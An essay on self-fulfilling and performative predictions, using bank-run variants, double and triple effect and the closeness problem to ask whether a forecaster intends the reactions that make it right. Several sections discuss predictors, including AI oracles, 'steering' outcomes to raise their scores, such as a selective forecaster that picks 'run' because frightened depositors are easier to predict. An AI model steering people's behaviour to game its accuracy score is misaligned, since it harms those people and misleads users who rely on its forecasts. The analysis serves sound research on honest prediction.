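# Self-fulfilling predictions and the line between intended and foreseen effects

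## What a self-fulfilling prediction is and why it raises a question about aims

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true at least partly because someone made it. The usual example is a bank run. Suppose a newspaper with a good record forecasts that depositors will soon rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. Readers with accounts there know that in a run the bank may run out of money before it has paid everyone, so they go early. Their withdrawals help cause the run that the newspaper forecast, and by the end of the week the bank has closed.

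Suppose also that the newspaper's forecaster wanted only to be right, and had no grudge against the bank or financial stake in its collapse. The forecast was right because people withdrew their savings. Did the forecaster use those withdrawals as a means to being right, or were they a side effect it foresaw? Many philosophers think the difference matters, because causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when using the same harm as a means would be wrong. Their stock case is the wartime bomber, where the difference is fairly easy to see. It is harder to see with a predictor (a person, an institution or a machine that issues forecasts), because the truth of the forecast depends on what other people do after reading it.

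### Merton's bank and later definitions

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a parable set in 1932. A rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue at the tellers' windows, more anxious depositors join them, and soon the bank really is insolvent. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" which then makes the false belief true. He thought it peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He was troubled by the "reign of error" that follows, in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

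Later writers have relaxed the requirement that the belief be false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which leads a second depositor to believe the same and also withdraw, and so on until the bank fails. Had the depositors believed otherwise, the bank would have survived. Biggs prefers "false or arbitrary", because sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. He also requires that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. That seems too strict here, because a depositor may know that the bank is sound and withdraw anyway, expecting others to panic. A forecast that sets off a run by such depositors still makes itself true.

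King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop both requirements. They count a prediction as self-fulfilling if the way people used it brought about the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway by some other route. They argue that such outcomes are usually unintended, because people predict to find out what is likely and commonly mistake something they influence for something they only observe. But they allow exceptions, such as a police captain who wants a forecast of crime borne out and demands extra-vigilant patrols in the area. The newspaper's forecaster falls between the captain and a predictor unaware of its influence. It knows it has influence and would like its forecast borne out, but it does nothing beyond publishing the forecast.

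Computer scientists use the wider term performative prediction for any forecast that influences the outcome it predicts, whether toward the forecast or away from it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty, which leads drivers to fill it. Merton called this kind of self-defeating forecast a "suicidal prophecy".

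People's reactions can raise a predictor's accuracy even when no one aims for that. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the player would take Box B alone, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. No system was actually predicting anything. The prediction was always "both" for some players and always "Box B alone" for the rest. Over the five rounds, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the players' choices changed. Part of this is probably plain learning, since Box B was always empty for the players whose prediction was "both", and taking it alone earned them nothing. Either way, a constant prediction has no aims, and its accuracy still improved through its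 effects on the players. So the newspaper's being right because of the withdrawals does not show that it aimed to cause them.

### Means, side effects and double effect

An end is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A means is an effect the agent relies on and aims at to reach an end. A foreseen side effect is an effect the agent expects but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's version of the two bombers example, quoted in Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, separates means from side effects while holding almost everything else fixed. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy. The terror bomber bombs a school to kill the children and so terrorise the population. The tactical bomber (Bratman's "Strategic Bomber") bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also kill the children in the school next door. He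 has worried about this and decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. The same children die in both raids, but their deaths are a means to victory for the terror bomber and an expected side effect for the tactical bomber.

The doctrine of double effect attaches moral weight to this. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a "merely foreseen side effect" of a good result when causing it as a means to the same result would be wrong. Its source is usually taken to be Thomas Aquinas on self-defence, where one act has two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and only the first need be intended. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gave the modern form in 1949. A person may perform an act with a good and a bad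 effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is in itself good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Because of the proportionality condition, "I only foresaw it" is never a full defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. In the doctrine, "intend" covers means as well as ultimate ends. Mangan defends this reading of Aquinas against a 1937 dissertation by Vicente Alonso, who held that Aquinas let a defender choose the attacker's death as a means, provided it was not the final goal. If the doctrine used "intend" in Alonso's sense, a forecaster who wanted only accuracy could never violate the condition on intention, whatever it did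 to the bank.

Di Nucci doubts that the two bombers support the doctrine. If both pilots believe that killing the children would help win the war and that destroying the plant would too, the terror bomber has picked the far worse of two workable plans, and that choice explains why we condemn him. If their beliefs differ, the tactical bomber might have bombed the school had he thought it useful. This is a good objection to using the case as evidence for a moral principle. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between means and side effects itself, but it gives us reason to spell out what an agent believes about causes before saying what the agent intends.

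By assumption, the newspaper's forecaster knows how readers will respond. Its case is awkward because the condition on intention and the condition on causal order seem to conflict. In the bombers' cases they agree, since the children's deaths help to win the war in the terror bomber's plan and contribute nothing in the tactical bomber's. The forecast's causal order looks like the terror bomber's. Publication leads to withdrawals, withdrawals make the run, and the run makes the forecast true. Yet the forecaster's state of mind may be much closer to the tactical bomber's. It may have published simply because it judged a run likely, treating its readers' reactions as one more fact. The run and the forecast's coming true are also hardly two separate events. This raises what philosophers call the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when an effect is so tightly bound to what an agent intends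 that it must count as intended too.

### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

All this assumes that a predictor whose forecasts affect events can be accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern denied this in 1928, arguing that any economic forecast published with authority would alter economic activity and so invalidate itself.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon (1954), writing about elections, replied by asking whether some forecast would still be correct after publication, even though publication changes the outcome. The question can be answered with a response function f, which gives the probability f(p) that the event happens if the forecast p is published. A correct public forecast is a fixed point of f, a value where f(p) = p. A theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if f is continuous, meaning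 that small changes in the forecast never make the probability jump.

For a single event, the proof uses the gap f(p) − p, where p and f(p) both lie between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because the gap is continuous, it must equal zero at some p, and there f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a drawing exercise in which anyone who draws a line from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

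The result also covers self-defeating forecasts. In a model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), a confident election forecast leads some of the favourite's voters to stay home, which makes the race closer. If a candidate would win with probability 0.9 without a published forecast, publishing 0.9 would lower that probability to about 0.64, making the forecast wrong. Publishing roughly 0.78 would produce a probability of roughly 0.78, so a correct public forecast exists, but it differs from the one that would be correct if kept private.

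The fixed-point theorem applies only if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe policy makers who impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing guarantees few cases and its absence guarantees many, so every forecast above one half makes the probability 0, every other forecast makes it 1, and no fixed point exists. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's complaint that continuous reaction functions misdescribe social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit. In otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction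 may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity is unnecessary if the predictor may randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can then always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. But such forecasts may be useless. In the distancing example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 50% and publishing slightly more than 50%. Many cases would follow about half the time, as forecast, but readers would learn nothing about which outcome was coming. The question about aims still arises, because a predictor that influences the outcome it forecasts can often be accurate.

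### Three correct forecasts for one bank

It may be available several times over. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the published probability of a run is p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product vanishes when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those are the fixed points. Other forecasts miss, by varying amounts:

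| Published probability of a run | Probability that results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

When the forecast is between 0.1 and 0.6, readers react calmly enough that the resulting probability is lower than the forecast, and when it is between 0.6 and 0.9, they are alarmed enough that the probability is higher. Suppose the newspaper keeps revising, each time publishing the probability that its last forecast produced. A forecast that started at 0.5 would fall towards 0.1, and one that started at 0.7 would rise towards 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 is also correct, but it is unstable, because any small deviation from it grows with each revision.

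A predictor would be telling the truth here whether it published 0.9 or 0.1, so honesty alone doesn't determine which to publish. Yet a run on the bank is nine times as likely if it publishes 0.9. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, takes this to be the real danger in AI systems built only to answer questions. People consult forecasters in order to be influenced by the answer, so influence itself is not a fault, but a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking among several self-consistent answers. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, which leaves it no choice to make. This remedy is not available to a predictor that must publish a single number.

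### How to grade the predictor

What such a predictor picks will depend on what counts, for it, as doing well. The standard way to grade probability forecasts is a scoring rule, which awards points according to the forecast and what then happened. Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic rule among others. With two possible outcomes, a predictor that gives a run the probability p scores

- 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the run happens, and
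- 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not.

Suppose the true probability of a run is q, and the forecast has no effect on it. Averaging the two scores with weights q and 1 − q gives an expected score that is highest at p = q and lower by 2(p − q)² for any other report. A rule is strictly proper if, as here, the predictor can maximise its expected score only by reporting its true probability. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the predictor earned p points for a run and 1 − p otherwise, it would do best to report 100% when it believed a run was 70% likely.

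The guarantee depends on the forecast having no effect on the event. Boeken and colleagues note that John McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on scoring, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. That assumption is false in the bank example. The probability f(p) depends on the report p, so there is no single q against which to compare the possible reports. A predictor can then raise its expected score by bringing its report closer to the probability that results, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by choosing a report that shifts this probability to where forecasts score better, which they call steering. In this example, f(p) varies only because depositors read p and decide what to do with their savings, so any gain from steering comes through their decisions.

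## Whether people's reactions are a means: tests for intention and the idea of triple effect

A predictor can gain from people's reactions without aiming at them, so we need a test for what an agent intends before we can say whether the newspaper's forecaster uses readers' withdrawals as a means. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which give the same answer for most ordinary actions but different answers for self-fulfilling forecasts.

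### Five versions of the bank run

The results depend on why the forecast came true and on what the forecaster knew. In each version below, the newspaper publishes a yes-or-no forecast that depositors will run on the bank this week. Readers rush to withdraw their money because of the forecast, and the run happens. The forecaster cares only about being right.

1. The doomed bank. Several large companies are already pulling out their deposits, and they alone will empty the bank. The readers arrive too late to make any difference. The forecaster knows all this.
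2. The spare rumour. The readers' withdrawals cause a run on Tuesday. If they had stayed at home, a rumour already spreading among other depositors would have caused one on Thursday. The forecaster knows about both.
3. The unaware forecaster. The bank is sound, and only the readers' withdrawals cause the run. The forecaster has misread the bank's accounts, expects a run whatever it publishes, and has no idea that its readers will react.
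4. The aware forecaster. The bank is sound, and the forecaster knows that only its readers will cause the run. It follows a fixed routine. It takes its model's initial guess, works out what readers would do if they saw it in print, and publishes the first forecast that would come true. This time the initial guess was "run", and it passed.
5. The selective forecaster. The bank is sound, and the forecaster knows that "run" and "no run" would each probably come true if published. It picks "run" because frightened depositors are easier to predict than calm ones.

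The selective forecaster's reasoning applies to Oesterheld and colleagues' hypothetical bank. A published forecast of 1 leads to a run with probability 0.946, while a forecast of 0 leads to no run with probability 0.919. A forecaster allowed only those two answers will be right slightly more often if it forecasts a run.

The doomed bank is close to what *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls a self-securing prophecy, where the forecast would have guaranteed the outcome but something else produced it. In the version with the spare rumour, the prophecy is "operative", meaning that it causes the outcome although another cause would otherwise have produced it. In the other three versions the prophecy is "transformative", because without it there would have been no run. Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, compares an operative prophecy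 to an opponent's blow that kills a boxer whose heart was about to fail anyway.

In practice these kinds are hard to tell apart. Mayli M.'s main example is a coma patient whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. Once he is dead, nobody can check whether he would have recovered. Likewise, an observer who saw only the forecast and the bank run could not tell the spare rumour from the aware forecaster. Evidence of a forecaster's aim has to come from what it believed and how it chose, because its accuracy would be the same either way.

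### Three tests that count the reactions as a means

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff argues that an intended effect is part of the agent's reason for acting, and that the action at least partly fails if the effect does not occur. Whether a foreseen side effect occurs makes no difference to the action's success. Duff's example is Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free some friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Even if he was certain that people would die, he did not intend their deaths, because his plan would have been just as successful had everyone survived. Duff still holds him fully responsible for killing them.

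Suppose the newspaper's readers had ignored the forecast. Nothing changes in the doomed bank version, and the run comes two days later in the spare rumour version, so the forecaster does not fail in either. In the other three versions there is no run, and a forecaster that wanted to be right has failed. But that failure is not enough to show that the forecaster intended the withdrawals. The unaware forecaster would also have failed without them, and nobody can intend an effect they have never thought of. Duff's other requirement, that the effect be part of the agent's reason for acting, rules out the unaware version.

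Dependence on an outcome is also weaker evidence of intention in a forecaster than in a bomber. If Mr Barrett's success had depended on people dying, that would have been a striking fact about his plan, but a forecaster's success always depends on the event forecast. A doctor who predicts a patient's death is wrong if the patient lives, but nobody infers that the doctor was aiming at the death. Duff's test doesn't apply to that death because it covers only the effects of what an agent does, and the prediction did not cause the death. When a forecast does cause the event, the event starts to look intended, even though the forecaster's attitude to it may be the same as the doctor's.

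The counterfactual test counts an effect as intended if the agent would not have acted had it believed that the effect would not follow. Markoc, in a thesis on double effect, separates three versions that philosophers have used. We imagine that the effect unexpectedly fails to occur, and ask whether this would have thwarted the agent's plan, led the agent to try something else to bring the effect about, or disappointed the agent. Markoc adds that the agent in the imagined situation must know the relevant facts. Otherwise the test could misjudge a bomber who aims at a munitions factory hidden by thick cloud and takes civilian deaths as a sign that he hit it. He would be dismayed to learn that the civilians were alive, though he never intended to kill them.

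In the doomed bank and spare rumour cases, the forecaster would have published "run" even if it had expected readers to ignore the prediction. The unaware forecaster would also have published it, because it never relied on readers' reactions. The aware and selective forecasters would not have published it if they had expected readers to ignore it, because they would have known the prediction would be false.

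Some defenders of double effect prefer a stricter definition of intention, on which an agent intends its ends and every state of affairs that it believes will be a link in the chain of causes leading to them. What would have happened otherwise is irrelevant. This changes the result for the spare rumour, because the forecaster knows that its forecast will in fact come true through its readers. Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Markoc quotes, similarly thought it nonsense to choose a means to an end and then deny intending that means.

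In the table, "yes" means that the readers' withdrawals count as intended if we use that test alone.

| Version | Failure test | Counterfactual test | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed bank | No | No | No |
| Spare rumour | No | No | Yes |
| Unaware forecaster | Yes | No | No |
| Aware forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selective forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement in the last two rows is fairly strong evidence that a forecaster uses its readers as a means when it knows they will make its forecast come true. The spare rumour is a harder case. A poisoner who knows that a second poisoner is ready to act still intends the first dose to kill, so a backup cannot by itself turn a means into a side effect. But the poisoner chose the dose to kill the victim, whereas the forecaster would have published the same forecast even if its readers had been unable to react. If that difference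 matters, an agent can know that an effect is a link in the causal chain without aiming at that effect.

### Kamm's third category

The philosopher Frances Kamm goes further and argues that an agent can act only because an effect will occur and still not intend it. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she calls this triple effect and places it between intended and merely foreseen effects. Liao describes her main illustration, the Party Case, in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*. A host wants to give a party to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not hold it if that meant cleaning up alone. But the guests will feel indebted, so they will help. According to Kamm, the host gives the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

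This is her reason for rejecting the counterfactual test. The host would cancel if the guests were not going to feel indebted, but is not throwing the party to make them feel that way. Liao contrasts this with a candidate for the board of a country club who throws a party so that friends will feel indebted and vote accordingly. Both hosts would cancel without the expected indebtedness, but only the candidate is trying to produce it.

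Markoc thinks Kamm is wrong to reject the test. He takes it to state a necessary condition for intending an effect, and thinks the Party Case refutes only the claim that the condition is sufficient. If he is right, the test can show that a forecaster did not intend an effect, but not that he did. It shows this for the forecaster in the first three versions of the bank run, but doesn't settle whether the aware and selective forecasters differ from each other as the two hosts do.

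A smaller example of Kamm's causes trouble for the strict definition. Someone who intends to open the wine carries in a tray of dessert, knowing that a friend has put a corkscrew on it. The corkscrew's arrival is part of the causal chain that leads to the open bottle. But the person is carrying the tray to bring in the dessert, and might refuse to make even a small extra effort to fetch a corkscrew. A forecaster could be in the same position. It might publish its bank forecast because the newspaper carries one every Monday, and afterwards enter the same forecast in a private contest, knowing that a run is now on its way. Its success in the contest depends on the withdrawals, although it did not publish in order to cause them. The strict definition would need to tie an effect to the particular act and its purpose.

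Kamm developed triple effect to deal with a harder variant of the trolley problem, Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert it, but that it would be wrong to save the five by pushing someone into the trolley's path. Double effect explains the difference, because only the person who pushes needs the victim to be hit. In the Loop Case, the side track curves back towards the five. Unless the trolley hits the one person on the loop and stops, it will go round and kill the five from the other direction. Hitting the one is now causally necessary for saving the five, just as it is in the pushing case. Thomson still thought it permissible to divert the trolley, asking what difference an extra bit of track could make,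 and concluded that we should give up double effect.

Kamm answers by dividing the rescue into two problems. At first the trolley is heading for the five from the front. Diverting it solves that problem but creates another, because the trolley will now approach them from behind. The second problem is solved because the one is in the way. Like the host who gives the party because the guests will feel indebted, the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the one, but need not be acting in order to hit anybody.

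Opinion on Loop is more divided than Thomson supposed, so this account has less to explain. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, cites an online survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser. About 90% of respondents approved of diverting the trolley in the original case and about 90% condemned pushing, but they split roughly evenly over a case modelled on Loop. Otsuka also notes that Kamm herself raised several problems for triple effect in *Intricate Ethics*, and Markoc reports that she no longer accepts it. She gave up a principle about which harms are permissible, but the psychological difference between the party host and the candidate remains, and the question about the forecaster depends only on that difference.

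### Bratman's marks and a predictor with one answer

Having set the counterfactual test aside, Kamm needed another way to tell whether the bystander intends to hit the one. She turned to Michael Bratman's account of intention. In the passage on his two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Bratman says that his main interest is in commonsense psychology and not in the moral principle. As Kamm reads him, an agent who intends an effect can be recognised by three marks:

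- The agent looks for ways to bring the effect about.
- If one way fails, the agent tries another.
- The agent rules out plans that conflict with the effect.

Kamm argues that the bystander in the Loop Case need not show any of them. The bystander notices that diverting the trolley will make it hit the one, but does not search for ways to bring this about. If the trolley were going to jump over the one, the bystander would not have to give it the extra push needed to make it hit. The bystander could also, without inconsistency, divert the trolley and then try to get the one out of the way. If the attempt failed, the five would live, and if it succeeded, they would be no worse off than before.

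Unlike the aware forecaster, the selective forecaster looks for ways to bring the effect about. It compares how readers would react to "run" and to "no run", then picks the prediction that produces the reaction it needs. The aware forecaster makes no such comparison, and only checks that its initial guess would come true.

Persistence is difficult to test in a predictor that gives only one answer and never gets a second attempt. We can still ask what it would have done if it had known that a plain article would frighten too few readers. The counterpart of Kamm's extra push might be a large photograph of people queueing outside a bank, which adds no information but would frighten more depositors into withdrawing their money. A forecaster that wants only to be right doesn't need the photograph, since it can be right by publishing "no run" instead. Its refusal to use the photograph is much weaker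 evidence of its aims than a bystander's refusal to give the extra push, because the bystander leaves five people to die, while the forecaster gives up little or nothing by changing its answer.

The remaining mark is more useful. Suppose an editor proposes printing a box beside the forecast to explain that the state insures every deposit, and suppose the box would calm readers. The forecaster in the doomed bank and spare rumour cases can agree to this, and the unaware forecaster will see no connection between the box and its forecast. The aware and selective forecasters must either reject the box or remove the word "run" from their forecasts. Kamm's bystander can create the danger and then try in good faith to rescue the victim, but these two can't predict a run and then try in good faith to prevent it, because success would make their forecast wrong when they could have made a correct one.

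| Version | Looks for ways to cause withdrawals | Tries again if one way fails | Rules out calming the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed bank | No | No | No |
| Spare rumour | No | No | No |
| Unaware forecaster | No | No | No |
| Aware forecaster | No | Unclear from one answer | Yes, once it has settled on "run" |
| Selective forecaster | Yes, by comparing forecasts | Unclear from one answer | Yes, once it has settled on "run" |

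On Kamm's reading, an agent who lacks any one of the marks does not intend the effect, so the aware forecaster would be cleared because it never looked for a way to frighten anyone. Liao objects that this clears too many people. Suppose our mortal enemy asks us at a party to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that he is fatally allergic to them. We had not planned to kill him or looked for a way to do it, but we notice the opportunity and pass the tray. Liao thinks we clearly intend his death, even if we would not try again should he decide not to eat the nuts. So it is no defence that the aware forecaster merely noticed what its readers would do, or that a single-answer predictor never tries twice. Markoc argues that someone could also show all three marks without intending the effect. If he and Liao are both right, the marks are neither necessary nor sufficient for intention.

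I read Liao's example as a good reason to stop relying on the marks, but it does not convict the aware forecaster.

The nuts example works because we imagine someone who wants the enemy dead. A guest who passed the nuts only because refusing seemed rude would be appallingly callous, but would not be trying to kill anyone. *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Hills, 2007), which also builds on Bratman, argues that we intend whatever we chose our plan in order to bring about. Someone who drives to the shops for food expects to wear down the tyres, but does not choose to drive for that purpose. By this standard, the selective forecaster intends the withdrawals, because it preferred one forecast to another for the sake of what readers would do. To judge the aware forecaster, we also need to know what the withdrawals contribute to its goal.

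### Removing an obstacle or delivering the end

In the Party Case the guests' indebtedness only removes an obstacle. The fun comes from the party, and the help with cleaning stops the mess from making the party a bad idea. A forecast can have the same structure. Suppose a run on a bank is coming whatever the newspaper does, but publishing the forecast will prompt the central bank to lend the bank enough to survive. The loan would make the forecast false, except that publishing will also lead enough extra depositors to withdraw their money to use up the loan. The forecaster publishes because of the extra withdrawals, but they merely undo a problem that publishing created. Otsuka gives this kind of reason for denying that the host acts in order to get the guests to clean up, arguing that people do not do something in order to mitigate the bad consequences of doing it.

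The aware forecaster is in a different position, because there was no run to report until its readers caused one. Otsuka's criticism of Kamm's account of Loop applies here. Diverting the trolley lessens the threat to the five only because the trolley will hit the one. Similarly, publishing "run" makes the forecaster right only because readers will withdraw their money.

Kamm would reply that diverting the trolley achieves something by itself, because it keeps the five from being hit from the front. Liao finds it implausible that anyone has this as an end. A trolley from behind is just as lethal and might even arrive sooner, so the bystander's end must be to stop the five from being hit at all. Kamm defends her division with a variant in which the diverted trolley stops on a button that sets a separate wagon rolling towards the five, and only the one's body will stop the wagon. She takes the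 variant to be morally the same as Loop, and since the wagon is plainly a new threat, she infers that the returning trolley is one too. Liao points out that, if the cases are alike, one could equally infer that the wagon is not a new threat.

Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, agrees that there is nothing particularly bad about being hit from the front. He also argues that Loop lacks the structure Kamm needs, in which one consideration defeats the case for acting and a second defeats the first. Because the one is on the track, the five are never in danger from behind, so there is nothing to defeat. Harrison Lee, commenting on the post, replied that the same is true of the party, since the host knows all along that the guests will clean up. Lee seems right, so the better objection concerns the worth of the initial aim. Pruss still wants to use triple effect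 in theology, to explain why God let Adam and Eve choose freely while knowing that they might sin. He thinks it fits because free choice is good in itself, even if no further good came of the sin.

We can therefore ask whether the forecaster has an aim that publishing "run" would serve even if the readers did nothing. A forecaster that wants only to be right has no such aim, because if they did nothing, its forecast would be false. But a newspaper might publish mainly to fill its Monday column, and insist on accuracy only as a condition of printing anything. The withdrawals would then remove an objection to publishing, and the comparison with the party host would be fair. The coma patient's doctors are even further from aiming at their prediction's success. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a similar case, in which the medical team knows that acting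 on the prognosis will make it true. The team acts to spare the patient the worst outcomes, and being proved right does not help it do so.

A defender of the aware forecaster might appeal to Otsuka's principle. By publishing, the forecaster runs the risk of being wrong, and the withdrawals remove this risk, so perhaps they only mitigate a bad consequence of its own act. But the forecaster could have avoided the risk by staying silent. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a flat forecast of "run" earns 1 point if the run happens and loses 1 if it does not. If silence earns nothing, the withdrawals both save the forecaster from a loss and earn it the point for which it published. Markoc's variation on the party is a closer match to this case than Kamm's original. In his version, the party's whole aim is to teach reciprocity, so the aim itself requires the guests' indebtedness, and it is no longer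 clear that the host does not intend it.

Kamm's defence of the host supports the same conclusion. She says the guests only eliminate the threat of a mess that they themselves present, and don't make the host better off than if they had never been there. The selective forecaster does improve its position through its readers' fear, because it is more likely to be right if it frightens them than if it leaves them calm.

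Liao doubts that even the host avoids using people. He imagines that we invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of the friend's company, but only because the friend will insist on paying. Even if we planned to pick up the bill and refuse the friend's first offer, we would still be treating the friend partly as a way of getting the bill paid. The example suggests that counting on someone's reaction can be objectionable even when we aren't trying to produce it, but whether it is objectionable is a moral question that no test for intention can settle.

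The best remaining argument for the aware forecaster is that it had no preference for a run. The bystander in the Loop Case has only one way to save the five, and it requires the trolley to hit the victim. The forecaster had two ways to be right, and would have been just as content with "no run" if its model had produced that answer first. This counts against the idea that it wanted to frighten anyone, but it does not show that the withdrawals were a side effect once the forecaster had settled on "run" and was relying on them to make it right. A burglar who tries the doors along a street and enters the first unlocked house still intends to enter that house, even if he would have been as happy with any other.

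## How closely an outcome must be tied to accuracy to be part of the aim

A burglar who enters a house to get the silver intends to enter the house, even if the silver is all he wants. A forecaster that knowingly relies on its readers' fear has a subtler excuse. It can admit that it used their withdrawals as a means to being right, yet deny that it intended the bank's failure. Philosophers have argued about excuses like this since the 1960s, under the name "the closeness problem".

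### The potholer and the bomber

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, discusses a party of potholers (cave explorers) who let a fat man lead them out of a cave. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might use it and then say that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that a doctrine of double effect that accepted this would be ridiculous. She took the same view of a surgeon who crushes a fetus's skull to save the mother and claims to have intended the crushing but not the death. She wrote that the crushing and the death are "much too close" for the doctrine to separate them.

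Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe closeness as transferring intention from what the agent strictly intends to the harm that comes with it. They find the notion obscure, and Foot had already warned that defenders of double effect would have trouble saying how close a harm must be to count as intended.

Jonathan Bennett made the problem worse in lectures published in 1981. His terror bomber says he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so his plan would still work if they miraculously came back to life afterwards. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offers a version without the miracle, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters and their government doesn't find out until it has surrendered. The bomber's excuse relies on what McMahan calls the narrow conception of an intended means, on which agents intend only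 what they believe to be minimally necessary for their ends. Very few plans strictly require anyone to be dead, so on this conception the doctrine would condemn very little.

One reply, given by both FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, and Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, is that the bomber meant to make the civilians look dead by killing them. He had no knock-out bombs and used no holograms. The deaths were therefore an earlier step in the same plan, and he has mistaken a means for a side effect. FitzPatrick concedes, though, that the bomber can still say his earlier step was only to hit the civilians hard enough to leave them looking dead. The potholers can make this kind of argument from the start, because they don't kill the man as a way of blowing him up. Answering them requires some account of closeness.

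### What causes accuracy and what it consists in

The forecaster's excuse resembles the potholers'. We can test it by changing one detail of the bank example, so that the newspaper forecasts that the bank will fail by Friday instead of forecasting a run. The bank is sound, but readers withdraw their money because of the article, and the bank closes on Thursday. The forecaster knew this would happen.

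Two links connect the withdrawals to the forecaster's success. First, the withdrawals cause the bank to fail. They are a separate event from the failure, they take several days to bring it about, and an emergency loan could still prevent it. Second, the failure makes the forecast true. Monday's newspaper said the bank would fail by Friday, so for the forecast to be true is just for the bank to fail by then. This second link is not causal, because the bank's closing on Thursday does not act on Monday's newspaper.

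The wording of a prediction determines which event makes it accurate. The newspaper forecast a run, so it was right because depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it would still have been right if a loan had then saved the bank. It could honestly say that it didn't need the bank to fail in order to be right, but it did need the withdrawals.

The second link is tighter than any link in the classic cases. In a later passage that Delaney quotes, Bennett allows that God could restore people who had been burnt to cinders. But God could not keep the bank open past Friday and also make the forecast true.

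| Agent | What the plan needs | Harm | Could the plan succeed without the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bomber | A wrecked munitions plant | Deaths in the school next door | Yes, if the school happens to be empty |
| Terror bomber | Civilians who look dead | Their deaths | Yes, if they hide and the enemy doesn't find out |
| Potholers | A clear way out | The fat man's death | Only by a miracle |
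| Forecaster | A true forecast that the bank will fail | The bank's failure | No |

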